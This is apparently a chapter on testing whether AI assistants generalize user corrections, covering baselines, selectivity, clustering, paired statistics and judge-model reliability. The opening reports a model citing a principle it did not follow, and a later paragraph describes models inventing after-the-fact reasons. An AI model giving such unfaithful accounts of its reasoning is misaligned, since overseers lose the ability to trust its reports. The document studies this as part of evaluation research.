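*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that did not follow the principle it cited. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

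A model may also try to follow a rule but apply it incorrectly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, with instructions to read from left to right and change its answer to "false" at the first counterexample. The instructions helped with shorter sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Stronger models may have less trouble. In the puzzle games of *Witness* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved every level when it was given the true rules, and its main difficulty without them was working out what they were.

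People can also follow a rule without being able to state it, as when they speak grammatically but can't explain the grammar. In HERO'S JOURNEY, the text adventure with hidden rules, Zheng and colleagues found that models that stated the rule better also tended to act on it more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Some models did fairly well even though their stated rules were almost entirely wrong. Zheng and colleagues think these models may have copied from the examples, so a model that acts well but states the rule poorly hasn't necessarily learned a rule it can't express.

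The model may also invent a reason afterwards. An assistant that only copied the format of the meeting sentence could still say that it writes the month in words to avoid confusing the day and month, which is a sensible reason it could have learned from any style guide.

### Predicting new answers from the stated rule

A tester can check whether a model uses its stated rule by comparing what the rule predicts for new cases with what the model does. Suppose a model's stated rule is to write the month in words in text for readers and leave data fields alone. When tested on equal numbers of new sentences and data fields, the model uses words in 90% of the sentences and 40% of the data fields (invented numbers). The stated rule correctly predicts 90% of the sentences and 60% of the data fields, or 75% overall. A rule of writing the month in words everywhere predicts 65%. The stated rule fits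 slightly better, but it mispredicts a quarter of the answers.

Mayne and colleagues measured how much a model's explanation helps others predict its answers. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models would then predict its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the normalized gain in accuracy, calculated the same way as for the ladder of programming problems. Across 18 models, explanations provided 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. But about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. So self-explanations are useful evidence on average, but a single one can be badly misleading.

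For the date correction, a person or another model can make the predictions after seeing the edit and a few of the assistant's answers. If the stated rule raises accuracy from 70% to 85%, the normalized gain is 0.5. The predictor must predict what this assistant will do, which may differ from what the user wants. The gain may be small for an ordinary date format because the predictor already expects it. The stated rule is more informative when the format is arbitrary, such as "3=April=2026".

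When a model explains an answer, the tester can change the supposed cause and run the case again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to investigate unexpected behavior. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers. With the parameters renamed `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had probably misled it. If an assistant says it left an invoice date in digits because the sentence was in a table, the tester can move the sentence into a letter and run it 30 times. If the date usually stays in digits, the table wasn't the reason.

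## Baselines, scoring and sample size, with a worked example

To interpret a score of 80% on new sentences, the tester needs to know what the same assistant would have scored without the correction. A full test therefore runs the same cases under four comparison conditions.

| Condition | What the assistant has | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected baseline | No correction | What the assistant already did |
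| Unrelated correction | A correction about something else, such as spelling | Whether any correction at all changes its behavior |
| Lookup baseline | The stored answer, for exact or close matches only | How far storage alone would get |
| Rule stated in full | The intended rule with its exceptions | How well the assistant follows the rule when it doesn't have to infer it |

The lookup baseline is a short program that returns the corrected meeting sentence whenever that sentence comes up again, and otherwise returns what the uncorrected assistant wrote. The tester should decide in advance what counts as a close match, such as the same sentence with different capitals or spacing. Roy Choudhury and colleagues addressed the same question differently, by scoring values from trials that had supplied no corrections.

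A model's performance when the prompt states the rule is a practical ceiling, though a system can occasionally beat it. In the altered arithmetic tests, for example, one model did worse on one rule when the prompt stated it than when the model saw only examples.

### An invented test of three systems

The numbers in this example are invented. Forty users have each corrected an assistant once, each with a different rule in mind, such as one about dates or one about currencies. For each rule, the tester has one repeat of the corrected example, five in-scope cases and five look-alikes. Systems A, B and C add different kinds of memory to the same model, so they share an uncorrected baseline. The first three columns show how often each system makes the user's change, which is right for repeats and in-scope cases and wrong for look-alikes.

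| | Repeats | In-scope | Look-alikes | Selectivity | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected baseline | 0% | 20% | 10% | 10 | |
| Unrelated correction | 0% | 24% | 10% | 14 | +4 |
| Lookup baseline | 100% | 20% | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| System A | 100% | 25% | 10% | 15 | +5 |
| System B | 100% | 85% | 60% | 25 | +15 |
| System C | 95% | 80% | 15% | 65 | +55 |
| Rule stated in full | 100% | 90% | 5% | 85 | +75 |

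The last column is baseline-corrected selectivity:

change = (in-scope after − look-alikes after) − (in-scope before − look-alikes before).

For C, this is (80 − 15) − (20 − 10) = 55 points. Subtracting the baseline matters because a model can be selective before anyone corrects it, as PairPref's models were when they chose replies without any memory.

System A behaves almost exactly like the lookup baseline. Its gain of 5 points is hardly more than the 4 points from an unrelated correction, so it may have learned nothing beyond the corrected examples. System B makes the change far more often in cases where the rule applies, but also in most look-alikes, so it over-applies the rule. System C comes closest to the intended rules. It gains 55 of the 75 points that the same model gains when given the full rules, so about a quarter of the possible improvement is missing.

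Reporting only in-scope success would rank B first, with 85% to C's 80%, and reporting only repeats would rank C last. Overall accuracy is a safer measure only if the mix of cases is sensible. With equal numbers of in-scope cases and look-alikes, C gets 82.5% right and B gets 62.5%. If nine out of ten cases were in scope, both would get 80.5%.

Selectivity can also be misleading on its own. A system that makes the change in 100% of in-scope cases and 50% of look-alikes has the same selectivity as one that makes it in 50% and 0%, but the first corrupts half of the user's data files and the second corrupts none. B's selectivity is higher than A's, yet many users would prefer A. Results should always include both rates alongside the difference between them.

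### Why 200 cases can carry the information of 77

The test has 200 in-scope cases, but they aren't 200 independent pieces of evidence. If a system misunderstands the date correction, it will probably get all five date cases wrong. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly results under the same rule go together. It is 0 if knowing one result says nothing about the others, and 1 if all the cases under a rule always succeed or fail together. With *n* cases in total and *m* cases per rule,

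effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.4, the 200 cases carry as much information as 200/2.6 ≈ 77 independent ones. The 95% margin of error around C's 80% then grows from about 5.5 points to 8.9. The table shows what the tester gains by adding cases in different ways.

| Rules | Cases per rule | Total cases | Effective number | Margin around 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 77 | ±8.9 points |
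| 40 | 10 | 400 | 87 | ±8.4 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 154 | ±6.3 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | ±5.5 points |

The amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rules but hardly increases when each rule gets twice as many cases. With 40 rules, even an unlimited number of cases would be worth only 100 independent ones. Adding a rule takes more work than adding a case, because each rule needs its own correction, exceptions and rival rules, but it is usually more useful. Each rule still needs a few cases, since with only one the tester couldn't tell a misunderstood rule from a slip.

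The statistician Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, the math problems that Apple's researchers generated from templates. He repeatedly drew 100 problems and looked at how much a small model's score varied from draw to draw. When the problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates, it was 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only about half the time. (With an unlimited supply of templates, the contrast would be somewhat smaller.)

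The correlation in that experiment was 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was typically about 0.03, so the 0.4 in the example could be far off for a real set of corrections. A pilot can provide an estimate, and Qiu recommends using at least 15 sources (here, rules). The estimate may not hold for another model, because the correlation depends on the model and the test.

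Two hundred sentences testing only the date rule can show quite precisely how an assistant handles this one correction, but they provide very little evidence about how it handles corrections in general. Even for the date rule, sentences from the same template need to be grouped in the analysis, and the result may depend on which sentence the user corrected. To check for this, the tester can repeat the test with several corrected examples of the same rule.

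### Comparing systems on the same cases

Most claims about learning are comparisons, such as before and after a correction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the differences on each case instead of comparing two averages. Some cases are easy for every system and others are hard for every system, and this shared variation cancels out in the differences. If *r* is the correlation between two sets of scores, the standard error of their difference is

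SE = √(SE<sub>1</sub>² + SE<sub>2</sub>² − 2*r*·SE<sub>1</sub>·SE<sub>2</sub>).

With equal standard errors and *r* = 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's own worked example puts the saving at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

Paired differences can also be clustered, and Miller provides a standard error for that case. Clustered standard errors were about three times as large as ordinary ones on a reading test with several questions per passage, but only 10% larger on another reading test.

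When every rule has the same number of cases, the tester computes the change in selectivity for each of the 40 rules, then takes the average and standard deviation of those 40 numbers. If the standard deviation is 30 points for each system, the standard error is 30/√40 ≈ 4.7 points, and the 95% margin is about 9 points either way.

A's gain of 5 points could then easily be chance. B's gain of 15 points probably isn't, but B is still not a good system, because it changes 60% of look-alikes.

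A tester can use the same numbers to calculate how many rules a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true change of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 7.85·*s*²/δ² rules, where *s* is the standard deviation across rules. With *s* = 30, it needs 71 rules to detect a change of 10 points and 283 to detect a change of 5. With 40 rules, the tester can distinguish C from A but can't determine whether A is slightly better than a lookup program.

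PairPref has 1,227 pairs but only 45 preferences, so Lu and colleagues accounted for clustering with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and measures how much the score varies. They sampled whole preferences instead of single pairs. The interval for Claude Opus 5 reached about 6 points either side of its selectivity. Judging from the published rates, treating the pairs as independent would have given only about 3 points. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes this kind of bootstrap.

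However, resampling can't make up for having very few rules. In Qiu's experiment with 10 templates, a bootstrap over whole templates produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), with ρ estimated from a pilot on other templates, raised coverage to at least 93%.

#### Asking more than once

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11% to 34% of the variation in scores to differences between a model's answers to the same prompt. Date formats probably vary less than creative writing, but comparisons based on one answer per case are still risky.

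Collecting several answers to each question reduces the variance of the score, but only up to a limit. In an example by Miller, the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly from trivial to impossible. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The tester should average the answers to each case first, because counting five answers to one newsletter request as five cases would bring back the clustering problem.

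A correction test should run the model at the temperature setting that users have. Temperature controls how random the model's output is. Miller advises against setting it to zero to reduce that randomness, because this can change the score. In one of his examples, a model that is right two-thirds of the time on average scores 75% at temperature zero.

A tester can check the whole procedure by running the uncorrected assistant twice and comparing the two runs as if one had received a correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, with two samples from the same model. If the analysis finds a significant difference between the two uncorrected runs, its margins are too narrow.

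If a tester makes 20 comparisons among equally good systems at the 5% level, on average one will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore combines pairing with a correction for multiple comparisons. That correction should cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the report.

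### Scoring free text

A program is the best scorer when the rule is about form, such as how to write dates. Programs can still make mistakes, so the tester should read a sample of the passing answers and a sample of the failing ones.

People have to judge whether an answer follows a rule such as "be less formal with my colleagues." They should see the rule, the case and the answer, but not which system wrote the answer or whether that system had received the correction. At least two people should label the same sample independently, so the tester can see how clear the rule is.

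Percent agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are. If 90% of the answers are acceptable, someone who approves everything without reading will agree with a careful labeler 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The person who approves everything gets a kappa of 0, while perfect agreement gives 1.

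Some answers fit neither label, such as a newsletter that contains both date formats or no date at all. PairPref excluded hedged replies, but a tester who keeps them can report the score twice, counting them first as successes and then as failures. If 8% of C's in-scope answers contain both formats, its in-scope rate is 80% by the first count and 72% by the second. An answer that omits a required date should count as a failure, because otherwise a system could improve its score by leaving dates out.

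Task quality needs its own score. A newsletter can have the date exactly right but leave out that the library is reopening. Yang and Liu used the same judge model to score the preference and, in a separate judgment without the preference criteria, to decide whether the answer was usable. With a single combined score, they could have missed that memory improved the preference score but also increased fabricated evidence.

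### How far to trust an automatic judge

Judge models often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, though this varies with the task. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect norms of research integrity, two judge models each agreed with the majority judgment of three people in about 91% of cases, with a kappa of about 0.86. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people, and 0.76 between people.

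*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares people and models on labeling tasks from 14 earlier studies, using a measure of agreement similar to kappa. In the seven tasks where people agreed most, they averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, people averaged 0.28, and those same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Low agreement with a judge may therefore mean that the rule is unclear, so the tester should check whether people agree with each other before replacing the judge.

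Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models with about 541,000 judgments in *Reliability without Validity*. On MT-Bench, where a judge compares two replies, 85% agreement with people corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the researchers left out of the percentage. With two equally common labels and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

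Two other results from the study matter more for a correction test. Several judges that did well on one benchmark did poorly on another, so a published kappa is a weak guide to how a judge will perform on a new task. Two judges also repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly while clearly favoring replies in a particular position, so getting the same verdict twice doesn't show that it is correct.

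Altered cases may be especially hard to judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews a study in which Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. Look-alikes are also designed to be confusing, so the tester should measure the judge's agreement with people separately on those cases.

#### What judge errors do to selectivity

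Errors that are equally common everywhere make selectivity look smaller than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two error measures to show how a judge distorts a score. Applied to corrections, sensitivity is the share of answers with the user's change that the judge recognizes, and specificity is the share of answers without it that the judge recognizes. The rate that the judge reports is then

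reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

The last term cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from another, so the measured selectivity is the true selectivity multiplied by the factor in the first brackets. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives enough detail about a judge of legal answers to calculate this factor. The judge was strict, rejecting 15% of the answers that people accepted but accepting only 3% of those that people rejected. The factor is 0.85 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.82, so a judge with these error rates would report C's gain of 55 points as about 45.

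Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous. Suppose a judge is perfect on in-scope cases but misses half of the unwanted changes in look-alikes. B's measured rate on look-alikes would be 30% instead of 60%, and the baseline's would be 5% instead of 10%. B's gain in selectivity would appear to be 40 points instead of 15.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it scores. For one judge on biology questions, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. On these questions, a correction that assumed equal error rates across models could rank the worse model first with high confidence.

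People should therefore label a sample of in-scope answers and a sample of look-alikes from each system, and the tester should estimate the judge's errors separately for each sample. This can take many labels. In one example by Lee and colleagues, where the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, it takes about 200 labeled answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, however many answers the judge scores.

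The choice of judge also adds uncertainty that more test cases can't remove. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models score 141 answers for safety. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the final score, and disagreements about particular answers for another 17%. The wording of the judges' instructions had almost no effect on its own. For a correction test, adding a second and third judge may reduce uncertainty more than adding another hundred answers.

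### A checklist for other people's claims

Suppose a company announces that its assistant "applies a single correction to new inputs 85% of the time". System B could make the same claim. These questions help a reader decide what such a number means:

1. What did the assistant do on the same inputs before the correction?
2. How often did it make the change in look-alikes? Inputs on unrelated subjects are too easy to count.
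3. What would a lookup program score? If it does well, the "new" inputs are too close to the corrected examples.
4. Did the testers write down the intended rule, its exceptions and its rivals before they saw the results, and does the test include cases that separate them?
5. How high does the same assistant score with the rule stated in full? If it reaches only 87%, then 85% is excellent.
6. How many different rules did the test cover? Thousands of inputs under three rules are weak evidence about a fourth.
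7. Does the margin of error treat the rule as the unit, or does it count every input and every repeated answer as independent?
8. Who scored the answers, did they know which system had written them, and how well did they agree beyond chance on look-alikes?
9. What happened to answers that hedged, left out the relevant detail or failed at the task?
10. Was the correction in the prompt, in a memory store or in the weights, and did any software repair the answers before scoring?
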